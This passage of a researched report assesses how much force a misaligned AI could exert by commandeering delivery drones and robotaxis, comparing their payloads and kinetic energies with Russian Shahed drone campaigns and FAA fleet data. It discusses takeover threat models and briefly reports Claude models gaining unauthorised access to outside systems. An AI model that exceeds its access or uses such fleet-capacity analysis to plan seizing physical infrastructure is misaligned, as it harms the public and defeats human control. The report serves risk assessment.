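# How much force commandeered delivery drones and robotaxis could exert compared with weapons

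## The takeover scenario and how force is measured

A delivery drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries parcels from a fixed hub to customers. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no driver on board. Companies run both in civilian fleets, which are groups of vehicles or aircraft that one company operates for ordinary business through shared software. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested that an AI system hostile to people could use these existing fleets to act in the physical world. How much force could these machines exert compared with munitions (objects built to destroy, such as shells, bombs, missiles and attack drones), and would it be enough to make a government do anything?

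The suggestion is part of a wider argument about AI takeover. In a takeover, a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend), or many copies of one working together, gains so much power that people can no longer overrule it. The obvious objection is that software has no army and no body with which to use force.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls this the best possible counterargument and then answers it. He writes that AI systems could "take control of existing robotic infrastructure (such as self-driving cars)", speed up robotics research, or build their own robots. He also doubts that a physical presence is necessary at all, since people already get a great deal done through others they have never met, and adds in a footnote that an AI could manipulate or pay humans. Cars appear in this passage only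 in that parenthesis. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more worth reading than its warnings.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, presents an earlier version of the argument. Karnofsky imagines AI systems spreading through the economy until they perhaps operate large numbers of cars, robots and military drones. They mostly behave well until they see a chance to act together. He expects something like this by default but says the danger does not depend on it, because a huge population of skilled people on another planet would be alarming enough even if they could reach Earth only through the internet. So if civilian fleets can exert little force, the takeover argument is weaker but can still rest on other means, such as human allies, money and real weapons.

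### Why seize machines instead of building them

Commandeering machines means taking control of them without their operator's consent. Its main advantage over building new ones is speed. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if cost were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant might take six to ten months. The world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the supply of precision gearboxes for their joints would currently limit output to roughly 500,000 a year.

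These estimates assume that ordinary human engineers and managers are in charge. A very capable AI might do better, but only up to a point. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that once machines do all physical work, output would double roughly once a year. That is extremely fast for an economy, but slow for anyone trying to build an army before the authorities notice.

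The argument from time works better for cars than for small drones. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. Production of FPV drones (small drones that a pilot flies using the view from an onboard camera) began in artisan workshops, and the war in Ukraine pushed it past two million a year.

This section assumes that a misaligned AI has already commandeered a civilian fleet and that the machines obey it. The assumption deliberately favours the scenario, because anything a fleet cannot do under full hostile control, it cannot do under partial control either. AI models have already gained unintended access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems after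 a configuration mistake left a test environment open to the internet. Each model worked alone and kept to its assigned task. Commandeering thousands of vehicles would be a large step beyond that.

### Warnings since 2014

This worry predates the robotaxi business. In July 2014 the Guardian reported on an internal FBI document about driverless cars, which were then mostly Google prototypes. Analysts in the bureau's Directorate of Intelligence wrote the document, according to International Business Times' *FBI Fears Self-Driving Cars Could Become 'Lethal Weapons'*, and they expected the cars to change what both police and criminals could do with a vehicle. eWeek, citing the Guardian, said the FBI thought the "game-changing" car could transform high-speed chases within years. Much of the concern was about the people inside, because a suspect who doesn't need to steer has both hands free and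 can look away from the road.

Techdirt's *FBI Thinks Driverless Cars Could Be Criminals' New Best Friends* (2014) argues that an ordinary car with a driver can already carry armed criminals or explosives and ignore every rule of safe driving, and that a self-driving car is an "incredibly expensive way to deliver a payload". This is a good reply to a worry about one criminal with one car, but it is weaker against the takeover scenario, where somebody else has paid for the cars and nobody has to recruit drivers. The comparison with ordinary cars still applies, though, because removing the driver does not make a car hit any harder. What human drivers have done with vehicles is therefore reasonable evidence of what a robotaxi could do.

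*Autonomous Vehicles* (Black, 2018), a January commentary for the research organisation RAND, discussed the FBI's finding alongside the attacks in Nice, Berlin, London and New York in which people drove vehicles into crowds. It also cited the security firm F-Secure, which reported evidence that the Islamic State was considering self-driving cars for the same purpose.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) appeared a month later and covered much broader ground. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford, and Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its 26 authors. The report considers only people and organisations that misuse AI or subvert someone else's, not an AI acting for itself, but three of its observations still apply. First, an autonomous drone that delivers packages need not differ much in capability from one that delivers explosives. Second, if one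 central system controls many robots, or if many robots run identical software, a single attack could make them all fail at once. Third, anyone who wants to attack with a drone "must source both the drone and the payload", and developed countries have long-standing and reasonably effective controls on explosive materials, so commandeering a delivery fleet would provide the drones but not the explosives.

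The fullest recent treatment is *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND. It counts cars and drones as robots and warns that millions of machines could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The possible culprits include misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The paper sorts the possible effects by severity, from intimidation through violence to considerable and then catastrophic damage, and reserves the last for states and organised groups. Its scenarios include disabled cars that cause traffic jams and drones that do harm just by crashing, and the most severe ones add explosives.

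Despite their paper's gloomy title, Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think that existing security practice, properly applied, could reduce the danger. They also argue that a specialised machine is less useful to an attacker than a general-purpose one, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less than a hacked humanoid. Delivery drones, which carry small boxes along a route, and robotaxis, which drive on roads, are both fairly specialised.

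The paper contains little quantitative analysis. Its main number is a head count that compares the world's robots with the far smaller federal civilian and military workforce of the United States. This count shows how hard the robots might be to supervise, but little about how much force they could exert, because it counts a vacuum cleaner the same as a truck and a soldier the same as a clerk.

### Destruction, disruption and coercion

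"Force" covers several effects that don't always occur together. Destruction leaves something broken or someone dead after the event is over, as when a fire burns down a warehouse. Disruption stops or slows normal activity without much lasting damage. A lorry that breaks down in a tunnel at rush hour can hold up thousands of people, but little effect remains an hour after it is towed away.

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening harm that can be continued or withheld. An electricity company does this when it warns a customer to pay or lose power. The warning works because the company can cut the power and will leave it on if the customer pays. Cutting people off at random, whether or not they paid, would cause a lot of harm but give them little reason to pay.

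A takeover needs more than destruction. Amodei makes a similar distinction in a footnote about human actors, where he argues that seizing power depends on whether one actor can gather enough strength to overcome everyone else, while people with little power can still cause destruction if the harm is much easier to cause than to prevent. A commandeered fleet could therefore be deadly without bringing its new controller any closer to running a country. How threats influence governments is a separate subject.

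### The measures

The first four measures are payload, range, speed and the number of machines. Payload is the mass a drone can carry besides its own airframe and its battery or fuel. Range is how far a machine can travel before it has to recharge or refuel, and it limits a drone that flies from a fixed hub to a circle around that hub. Speed affects how long others have to react and how violent a collision is.

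Kinetic energy, the energy a body has because it is moving, combines mass and speed:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

The energy is in joules when the mass $m$ is in kilograms and the speed $v$ is in metres per second. A 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) has ½ × 1,500 × 20² = 300,000 joules of kinetic energy, or 0.3 megajoules. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, while doubling the speed quadruples it. A 10-kilogram drone at the same speed as the car has 2,000 joules, 1/150 of the car's energy.

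To compare such figures with munitions it helps to have a common unit. TNT equivalent expresses an amount of energy as the mass of the explosive TNT that releases it, at 4.184 megajoules per kilogram:

$$M_{\text{TNT}} = \frac{E}{4.184 \text{ MJ/kg}}$$

The 4.184 megajoules in a kilogram of TNT equal exactly 1,000 food calories. A day's meals of 2,000 calories therefore contain 8.368 megajoules, the same energy as 2 kilograms of TNT.

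For many machines at once, the useful figure is delivered payload:

$$D = N \times s \times p$$

Here $N$ is the number launched, $s$ the share that arrive and $p$ the payload of each. If a medical charity sends out 200 drones carrying 2 kilograms of supplies each and 95% of them arrive, it delivers 200 × 0.95 × 2 = 380 kilograms, which one ordinary delivery van could carry in a single trip. For parcels, $s$ is normally close to one. For weapons, $s$ is the hit rate, the share of launched weapons that strike their intended target, and air defences are meant to lower it.

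Each of these numbers is misleading on its own. The moving car above has the energy of about 72 grams of TNT, which is also roughly the food energy in a boiled egg. The body releases the egg's energy over hours, while the car transfers its energy in a fraction of a second to whatever it hits. The harm also depends on what that is, since the same car has very different effects on an empty field, a concrete wall and a person. An explosion spreads blast and fragments outwards, while a car strikes only what lies in its path. A TNT equivalent therefore expresses only an amount of energy and can't be used to predict casualties or damage.

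Payload also has a limitation as a measure, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of cargo. Two kilograms of bandages and two kilograms of explosive are the same payload, but the controls on dangerous materials that Brundage and colleagues describe make the explosive harder to obtain. The delivered payload of a commandeered delivery fleet is therefore an upper limit on what the aircraft could carry, which may be far more than the weight of any harmful cargo they actually have on board.

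Fleet size also overstates the force a company's machines could exert, because the total includes those that are charging, under repair or in the wrong city. A better measure is the number that can act at once within reach of the same place. If a company owns 1,000 drones but its hubs can launch only 50 at a time, the first wave is 50, and the people under attack have until the next wave to respond.

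These scales hardly measure disruption. A robotaxi stopped across a junction has no kinetic energy and may be carrying nothing, yet it can hold up a street full of traffic. Its effect can be measured in hours of delay and the number of people who have to wait.

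## The long-range drone campaigns of Russia and Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers a military comparison for what a civilian fleet could do. Since September 2022, Russia has bombarded Ukrainian cities and power stations with one-way attack drones, which are long-range drones that carry a warhead and explode on impact. Ukraine now attacks Russian refineries and factories with its own drones. Both countries use large numbers of purpose-built weapons to try to change what the other's government does.

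### The Shahed-136 and the Geran

Iran designed the Shahed-136, and Russia builds its own version under licence and calls it the Geran. *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026), a brief for the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, describes a triangular aircraft about 3.5 metres long that weighs roughly 200 kilograms at launch. A piston engine drives a rear propeller, and the drone cruises at about 185 kilometres an hour. The warhead weighs between 40 and 90 kilograms, depending on the version, and estimates of the range run from 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres. The basic model has no camera and steers by satellite signals and motion sensors towards coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so it can hit a substation or a fuel depot but is poorly suited to moving targets.

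*From Shahed to Geran*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes later versions that relay radio signals to one another, so that an operator in Russia can watch live video and redirect a drone in flight. Russia has also fitted drones with jet engines to outrun Ukraine's defences. The Geran-4, which appeared in 2026, has a top speed of about 500 kilometres an hour. The Geran-5, from the same year, looks more like a cruise missile, and according to Reed it reportedly carries a 90-kilogram warhead.

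The table compares the propeller-driven drone with three older munitions: the shell, the glide bomb and the cruise missile. A glide bomb is an ordinary bomb fitted with wings and a guidance kit, and an aircraft releases it some distance from the target. A cruise missile flies under its own power like a small pilotless jet. The figures for these three are rounded values for common types.

| Munition | Explosive mass | Range | Speed |
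|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell (155 mm) | 7–11 kg | 20–30 km | about 3,000 km/h on leaving the gun |
| Shahed-136 or Geran-2 | 40–90 kg (whole warhead) | 1,000–2,500 km | about 185 km/h |
| Glide bomb (Russian, 500 kg) | 200–300 kg | 40–70 km | up to about 1,000 km/h |
| Cruise missile (Russian Kh-101) | 400–450 kg (whole warhead) | 2,500 km or more | 700–950 km/h |

The drone has a range similar to a cruise missile's, but a much smaller warhead and about a quarter of the speed. Some missiles carry even heavier warheads, such as the 1,000-kilogram one on Russia's Kh-22, originally built to sink ships.

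Reed puts the effective charge of a Shahed at about 40 kilograms, comparable to several 155-millimetre shells and enough to destroy or badly damage a substation. Forty kilograms of TNT releases 167 megajoules, more than 550 times the kinetic energy of the moving car in the earlier example.

### How much gets through

Russia launched a handful of Shaheds in September 2022 and about 250 the following month. In 2025 it launched around 55,000, according to CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* (2026), along with just under 2,000 missiles.

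The latest monthly figures come from Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, a newsletter that compiles what the two militaries report. In November 2026 Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones, 7.3% more than in October. The largest attack involved 707 and the smallest 96. Ukraine reported downing 5,284 of the month's drones, or 82%. That leaves:

$$6{,}421 - 5{,}284 = 1{,}137 \text{ drones}$$

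$$1{,}137 \times 50 \text{ kg} = 56{,}850 \text{ kg} \approx 57 \text{ tonnes}$$

This is the delivered payload $D = N \times s \times p$ from the previous section, with $N$ = 6,421 drones, $s$ = 0.177 and $p$ = 50 kilograms. If the Ukrainian count is right, at most 1,137 drones got through. Fewer hit a worthwhile target, because a drone can evade the defences and still crash or miss.

Some of the 1,137 may also have been decoys, cheap unarmed drones that Russia mixes in to confuse radar crews and use up interceptors. Owl Insight thinks there were probably few of them in November, while CSIS describes them as a significant portion of each wave in the campaign up to early 2026. The delivered payload falls to 51 tonnes if one in ten of the drones that got through was a decoy, and to 38 tonnes if one in three was.

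Other errors would push the total up. It would be about 102 tonnes if all 1,137 drones carried 90-kilogram warheads, and it would also rise if Ukraine overstated its successes. The tallies are imperfect, because Owl Insight lists at least 159 missiles launched and at least 194 downed, which can't both be complete. The 57 tonnes is a rough estimate for a heavy month.

Spread over 30 days, this weight comes to just under two tonnes a day, which a couple of large vans could carry. Fifty-seven Kh-22 missiles would deliver the 30-day total. The campaign does so much harm despite the small weight because the cargo is explosive and reaches places that Russia has chosen, hundreds of kilometres behind the front.

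Speed made a large difference to whether a drone got through. Of the 6,421 launched, 2,809 had jet engines. Ukraine downed 2,062 of these, and the other 747 (27%) got through. Of the remaining 3,612, which were propeller drones and decoys, only 390 (11%) got through. Jets made up 44% of the launches but about two thirds of the drones that Ukraine failed to stop.

A campaign on this scale also depends on factories, because every drone flies only once. Reed reports that Russia's main plant, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, was making about 170 a day by the spring of 2025. In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief put Russian drone output at around 404 a day, a figure that probably includes decoys and other types. Reed puts the general price of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000 but says Russia was paying about $70,000 in 2025, down from roughly $200,000 in 2022. At $35,000 to $70,000 each, November's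 drones would have cost between $225 million and $450 million. Someone who commandeered a civilian fleet and used up its aircraft in this way would have no such factories to replace them, so their attacks would be much weaker in the second month.

### Why published hit rates disagree

Published estimates of the Shahed's hit rate range from under 10% to nearly 20%. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* gives the low figure, based on Ukrainian air force reports from September 2022 to December 2024 in which about 90% of the drones failed to reach their targets. In *Russia’s Massed Strikes*, also for CSIS, Jensen and Atalan (2025) found that the hit rate had risen from below 10% to nearly 20%. They attribute the rise to changes in Russian tactics, with drones flying higher, where radar coverage has gaps, and arriving in staggered waves that forced the defenders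 to spread out.

So part of the disagreement comes from differences in dates. The interception rate has also changed sharply within a few months, which a two-year average would not show. According to CSIS, Ukraine's rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% that May, so the share of drones that escaped fell from 23% to 3%. What appears to be a Russian technical report attributed the rise to a flaw in the design of a satellite antenna.

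Decoys distort the figures too. Suppose Russia launches 60 armed drones and 40 decoys, and ten armed drones hit their targets. The hit rate is 10% for all drones launched but 17% for the armed ones. The Ukrainian data behind the low estimate do not separate real Shaheds from decoys and cheaper imitations, so CSIS acknowledges that Russia's armed drones may be more effective than the calculation suggests.

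Subtracting November's interceptions from its launches leaves 18%, which is a ceiling on the hit rate because not every drone that escapes interception hits its target. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, still puts the penetration rate of cheap drones at 8–10%. Both figures can be reasonable, given how much the rate varies and how differently people count.

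In the same early data, missiles reached their targets far more often than drones, 90% of the time for Iskander-M ballistic missiles and 95% for Kh-22s. CSIS still finds that drones are the cheapest way to hit a target, at about $350,000 per hit, compared with around $1 million for the Kh-22. But those prices work out at roughly $7,000 per kilogram of warhead delivered by drone and $1,000 by Kh-22, so drones are good value only when a small warhead is enough.

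### Civilians killed and injured

The UN counts civilian casualties from long-range missiles and drones together. In October 2026 these weapons killed at least 177 civilians in Ukraine and injured 1,108, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026). That was 55% of all the civilian casualties the mission verified that month. For September, EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026) reports UN figures of 165 killed and 1,119 injured.

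The toll was lower earlier in the year. Long-range weapons killed 126 civilians and injured 907 in June, according to *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — June 2026* (2026) from the UN human rights office (OHCHR). They killed 115 and injured 803 in May, according to OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026). Over these four months, they killed 583 civilians and injured 3,937. In all of 2025 they killed 686 civilians, according to Ukrinform's *UN confirms over 15,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine*.

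These are minimum figures, and later checks tend to raise them. The UN first counted 274 civilians killed and 1,763 injured by all weapons in May, then revised this a month later to 282 and 1,794. The most recent total for all weapons, covering January to October 2026, is 2,957 killed and 17,218 injured. That total includes artillery, glide bombs, mines and the short-range drones used to target people near the front, so it can't be used to measure the long-range campaign.

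The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that casualties from long-range weapons were 60% higher than in the first half of 2025.

The death figures combine drones and missiles, so dividing them by the number of drones would not give the lethality of one drone. A single missile can carry ten times the explosive of a Shahed. The figures also come from a defended country with years of practice at protecting itself, where alarms send people to shelters almost every night.

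### What the bombardment of Ukraine has achieved

Russia wants large concessions from Ukraine. According to CSIS, these include withdrawing from the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia areas, becoming neutral, and giving up hopes of joining NATO. CSIS describes the bombardment as a punishment strategy, in which Russia makes life in Ukraine so hard that accepting its terms starts to seem better than continuing to fight.

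Russia seems to adjust its attacks to diplomacy, as a coercive campaign would require. Jensen and Atalan count more than 6,300 drones and missiles in July 2025 but only about 3,300 in August, while talks with President Trump were under way. The gap between major barrages, which averaged about eight days that year, stretched to 38. On the weekend of 7–8 September, Russia launched over 800 munitions in its largest attack yet and set fire to Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers building. No settlement followed. The pause also let Russia rebuild its stocks, so diplomacy may not be the only reason for it.

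CSIS counts 358 regional damage reports in 2023, 650 in 2024 and 1,553 in 2025. In a typical region on the front line, the number of days a month with reported damage rose from two in 2023 to twelve in 2025, while in a typical rear region it rose only from two to three. The count of days doesn't reflect severity, because a day with one damaged roof counts the same as a day with a wrecked power station.

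Damage reports have grown much more slowly than launches. Ukrainian air force data record about 14,700 one-way attack drones from September 2022 to the end of 2024. The 55,000 launched in 2025 were nearly four times that number. Damage reports in 2025 were only about one and a half times those of 2023 and 2024 combined. Some of this gap probably comes from how reports are counted, since many hits in one region on one day may add little to the total. But Ukraine also shot down most of the extra drones, and many that got through hit places Russia had already damaged.

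The most visible damage has been to Ukraine's electricity supply. On the night of 13 December 2025, missiles and nearly 500 drones left more than a million Ukrainians without power. In October 2026 Russia again stepped up its attacks on the energy system, and the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reported scheduled rolling power cuts across the country and interruptions to the water supply in some cities.

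In Kaushal and Cranny-Evans's account of how Russia arrived at this campaign, its planners expected a short war in 2022 and hoped that a limited number of accurate missiles would throw Ukraine into disarray. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans recorded roughly 150 cruise missile strikes across a large country in the first month, whereas the United States fired 300 cruise missiles in the first three days of the 1991 Gulf War. The early strikes were too few and too scattered, and Russia rarely struck damaged targets again to finish destroying them.

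Late in 2022 a new commander made Russia's air campaign more unified, and Shahed drones arrived in large numbers. After that, 50–70% of the strikes targeted the power grid, depending on the season. Russia used drones against smaller sites such as substations and kept its big missiles for major power plants. It also increasingly followed missile strikes with drone strikes in the same area, from an average of 3.6 per missile strike in 2024 to seven by 2026. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans suggest that these drone strikes may be meant to prevent repairs, though they also offer another explanation, that drones take longer to set up than missiles. They conclude that the campaign changed from an attempted knockout blow into a long effort to erode Ukraine's economy.

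### Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries

Ukraine's campaign is harder to measure because Ukraine doesn't publish how many drones it launches. The Russian defence ministry says it destroyed 19,105 Ukrainian drones in October 2026 and 15,848 in November. Owl Insight considers the ministry's data heavily manipulated, because photographs and videos keep showing targets that Ukraine has hit. Without a launch total or typical warhead weights, there is no way to repeat the 57-tonne calculation for Ukraine.

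Most of the targets are industrial, including chemical plants and oil refineries. Refineries turn crude oil into the petrol and diesel that the army and the public need, and Russia earns money by exporting the surplus. In October 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that Ukrainian attacks had cut Russian crude processing by about 500,000 barrels a day, causing fuel shortages at home and reducing exports. That was roughly a tenth of what Russian refineries normally process. The estimate predates the attacks of late 2026, so it is a poor guide to current losses.

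Still, disrupting a tenth of a major oil producer's refining is a large effect for relatively cheap aircraft. A small warhead can't flatten a refinery, but a fire and the repairs after it can keep part of the plant shut for weeks. Civilians have also died in this campaign. Russian authorities reported 250 people killed and 1,596 injured inside Russia in the first half of 2026, from all kinds of attack. Russia has kept fighting despite the fuel shortages and lost income.

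### No surrender, but heavy costs

Neither government has given in, which is strong evidence against the idea that cheap drones can force a country to obey. The evidence is stronger still because Ukraine has also faced thousands of missiles, glide bombs and a large invading army, and the combination has not broken its political cohesion or forced a quick settlement. Reed concludes from recent conflicts that one-way attack drones strain defences "without, on their own, compelling an adversary to abandon its aims".

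The case is a limited test because Ukraine receives weapons and money from abroad, and Russia's demands come close to asking it to give up its independence, which almost any country would resist. A government with weaker defences or facing a smaller demand might yield sooner. Iran's attack on the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain in February 2026 shows how little a few Shaheds can do to a well-defended site. Some got through, but they did minimal damage and the base stayed in operation. Yet in January 2024 a single drone from an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at an outpost in Jordan.

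The other reading of the war, which has a good deal of truth to it, is that the drones work slowly, by making resistance expensive. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, a hundred times as much as many Shaheds, and a defender who relied on it would soon run out of missiles. Ukraine mostly avoids this by using jamming, guns that cost about $5,000 a burst, and small interceptor drones, whose numbers reached around 1,000 a day in 2026. Even cheap defences become a heavy burden when crews must use them thousands of times a month across a whole country. Repairs, spare transformers and lost production add to the cost.

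CSIS goes further, arguing that such strikes can shape the long-term conditions in which a state fights, governs and negotiates, even if they bring no political collapse. This is surely true, but the claim is weaker than it sounds, because any attack that imposes large expenses on a state changes those conditions. The strikes would count as successful coercion only if the expenses changed a decision, and CSIS names no concession that the bombardment has won from Ukraine.

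Kaushal and Cranny-Evans doubt that Russia would rely on the same methods in a war with NATO, because its planners expect the opening period of such a war to be decisive, and munitions of which only 8–10% get through are of limited use to an attacker who needs early results. They expect Russia to invest more in missiles that reliably reach their targets. This counts against the takeover scenario, where the main advantage of existing machines is that they are available at once. Russia has had factories, purpose-built warheads and more than four years, and its drones have gradually worn Ukraine down rather than brought a quick victory.

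## The delivery-drone networks of Amazon, Wing and Zipline

Unlike Russia's one-way attack drones, delivery drones carry small parcels and fly many times a day, mostly over suburbs. Amazon, Wing and Zipline run large, well-documented networks in the United States. Amazon's drone business is called Prime Air, Wing belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Zipline began by flying blood and vaccines to clinics in Rwanda and Ghana. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, reviews the environmental effects of these services, and its filings describe the aircraft in detail.

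### How a delivery network works

Each flight starts at a hub, where the drones charge and usually collect their packages. The FAA's national *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2026) describes the typical trip. Software sets the route before takeoff. The drone climbs to less than 120 metres, flies to a customer within 8 to 16 kilometres, hovers while it releases the package, and returns to a hub.

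Amazon puts its hubs beside its warehouses. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2026), which covers 22 sites in Texas, lists paved pads, battery storage, a control station and a fence. Amazon's current drone, the MK30, carries one package inside its body. At the customer's house, it descends to about four metres, opens a pair of doors and drops the package.

The FAA's *Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC* (2025) describes Wing's hubs, called nests, as fenced parts of car parks that hold up to 24 drones. A drone takes off empty, hovers at seven metres to pick up a package, and later lowers it to the customer on a line. Wing also uses autoloaders, Y-shaped stands that hold a package where a passing drone's hook can catch it.

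Zipline's newer aircraft, the P2, stays about 90 metres up and lowers a pod that has its own propeller and cameras. Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America’s backyards* describes the docks as metal posts with awnings, which the drones plug into from below. A drone doesn't have to return to the dock it left. Zipline manages all its American flights from two remote operations centres. Brundage and colleagues warned about this kind of central control over many machines.

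The table gives the FAA's figures in metric units.

| Aircraft | Takeoff mass | Payload | Cruise speed | Service radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon MK30 | 38 kg | 2.3 kg | 107 km/h | 12 km |
| Wing Hummingbird 7000W-B | 6.4 kg | 1.0–1.2 kg | 94 km/h | 10 km |
| Wing Hummingbird 8000-A | 11 kg | 2.3–3.0 kg | 94 km/h | 10 km |
| Zipline P2 | 29 kg | 3.6 kg | 76 km/h | 16 km |

Wing's payloads are given as ranges because two FAA documents list different figures. Other sources differ too. Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* gives Wing a 12-mile radius, twice the FAA's figure, and Zipline gave its cruise speed as 113 kilometres an hour in written answers published in DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026). These differences are too small to affect the comparison with munitions. The largest payload among the 11 aircraft in the FAA's national review is 4.5 kilograms, for a drone from another company,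 DroneUp.

### The energy of a collision

Even a drone with harmless cargo can do damage by hitting something. For a fully loaded MK30 at its normal cruising speed of about 30 metres per second:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 37.8 \times 30^2 \approx 17{,}000 \text{ J}$$

$$M_{\text{TNT}} = \frac{0.017 \text{ MJ}}{4.184 \text{ MJ/kg}} \approx 0.004 \text{ kg}$$

Amazon's MK30 has 17 kilojoules of kinetic energy, equal to about 4 grams of TNT and roughly one eighteenth of the energy of the moving car in the first section. Nearly 10,000 MK30s would together have the energy of one Shahed's charge, approximately 40 kilograms of TNT. Zipline's P2 has 6.4 kilojoules at the cruise speed given by the FAA, and Wing's two aircraft have 3.8 and 2.2.

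An MK30 at 115 metres, near the top of its usual altitude range, also has 43 kilojoules of potential energy from its height, though air resistance would absorb part of this during a fall. Even the full amount would bring its total energy to the equivalent of only about 14 grams of TNT.

A 38-kilogram object travelling at more than 100 kilometres an hour can still kill someone, but buildings are much less vulnerable. DroneXL's *Amazon Prime Air* (2026), a drone news site's page tracking the company, lists nine American incidents between December 2024 and November 2026, including crashes, unplanned landings and a package that fell into a swimming pool. None caused a serious injury. In February 2026 an MK30 hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and fell to the pavement with its propellers still turning. In November another came to rest on a garage roof in Michigan and damaged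 some shingles.

These accidents are weak evidence of what a hostile controller could do to people in the open, because the drones were designed to avoid people and obstacles, and some were probably flying slowly. But the accidents are consistent with the energy calculation, which suggests that a delivery drone without dangerous cargo can do far less damage than a munition.

### The 25,000-load comparison

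Cargo makes a much larger difference than speed. Russian drones could have delivered about 57 tonnes of warheads in November 2026. The MK30 carries 5 pounds, or 2.27 kilograms, so the same weight would take:

$$\frac{57{,}000 \text{ kg}}{2.27 \text{ kg}} \approx 25{,}000 \text{ loads}$$

One 50-kilogram Shahed warhead weighs as much as about 22 MK30 loads, and a single load weighs less than the explosive in one 155-millimetre artillery shell. To match the warhead's weight, all of those loads would have to be explosive and reach the target. Even then, many small charges usually do less damage to a solid structure than one large charge of the same total weight.

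The best reply to this comparison is that 25,000 loads do not require 25,000 drones. An MK30, unlike a Shahed, can drop its package, fly home and take another. DroneXL puts Amazon's authorised total at 40,000 flights a day. Using the formula for delivered payload from the first section, with every drone full and every flight successful:

$$40{,}000 \times 1 \times 2.27 \text{ kg} \approx 91 \text{ tonnes a day}$$

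On paper, then, Amazon could move more in one day than Russia's drones delivered in the whole of November.

Adding Wing and Zipline strengthens the objection. DroneXL's *Wing* (2026) counts 368 authorised nests, which could make 147,200 flights a day. Wing expects the smaller Hummingbird to make up 70 to 80% of its Dallas–Fort Worth fleet. With that mix everywhere, Wing could carry about 220 tonnes a day. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2025) allows Zipline up to 75 sites around Dallas and Fort Worth, with 400 deliveries a day from each, which adds about 109 tonnes. The theoretical total for all three companies is roughly 420 tonnes a day.

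### Flights the companies actually make

The authorised numbers are permissions and give little indication of what the networks can do. In its national review, the FAA set a threshold of 1,150 daily deliveries per hub by calculating the noise people underneath would hear. The 40,000 figure for Amazon seems to include hubs that the FAA had not finished reviewing. The completed reviews in DroneXL's table add up to about 35,500 flights a day, and four hubs still under review account for another 4,000.

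A hostile controller would ignore noise limits, so the physical limits matter more. Amazon's operations manager in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, told a local club in September 2026 that the hub there holds 20 MK30 drones and can fly ten at once. Ten drones could make 1,000 deliveries in a 15-hour day only if flights averaged nine minutes or less. A round trip to the edge of the service area takes about 14 minutes, not counting charging and reloading.

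Amazon's actual traffic is far lower, but its size is unclear. In August 2026 the company reported a total of more than 70,000 flights but didn't give the period. At about the same time, the head of Prime Air said it had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages that year, according to *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars* (Sataua, 2026). Scientific American gives only about 16,000 deliveries since 2022, which may be an older count. If all 70,000 flights took place between January and mid-August, Amazon averaged about 300 a day, carrying at most 0.7 tonnes daily. If it delivered 300,000 packages in that time, it averaged 1,300 a day, weighing at most 3 tonnes.

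Walmart uses both Wing and Zipline, and its delivery counts are a better indication of current drone traffic. It announced its millionth drone delivery in May 2026 and was approaching two million by late August, which suggests nearly 10,000 deliveries a day. If every drone carried a full load, they would deliver between 10 and 36 tonnes a day, depending on the aircraft.

The traffic figures weaken the objection but don't refute it, because American delivery drones could probably already carry more than the two tonnes a day that Russia's drones averaged in November. Whether the delivery drones could exert comparable force depends on how many there are, where they can fly and what they have on board.

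### How many drones there are

None of the three companies publishes the size of its American fleet. DroneXL asked Amazon how many MK30s were in service and received no answer. Wing did not answer 30 written questions, including how many nests were active and how many aircraft each used. Zipline answered some questions but did not say how many P2s it had.

A rough estimate is possible for Amazon. DroneXL's headline figure is 43 approved hubs. If each held 20 drones, as Baton Rouge does, the fleet would number 860. This may be too high, because the same page's breakdown by state adds up to only 36 hubs, and some approved hubs may not have opened. Flying once each, 860 MK30s could carry:

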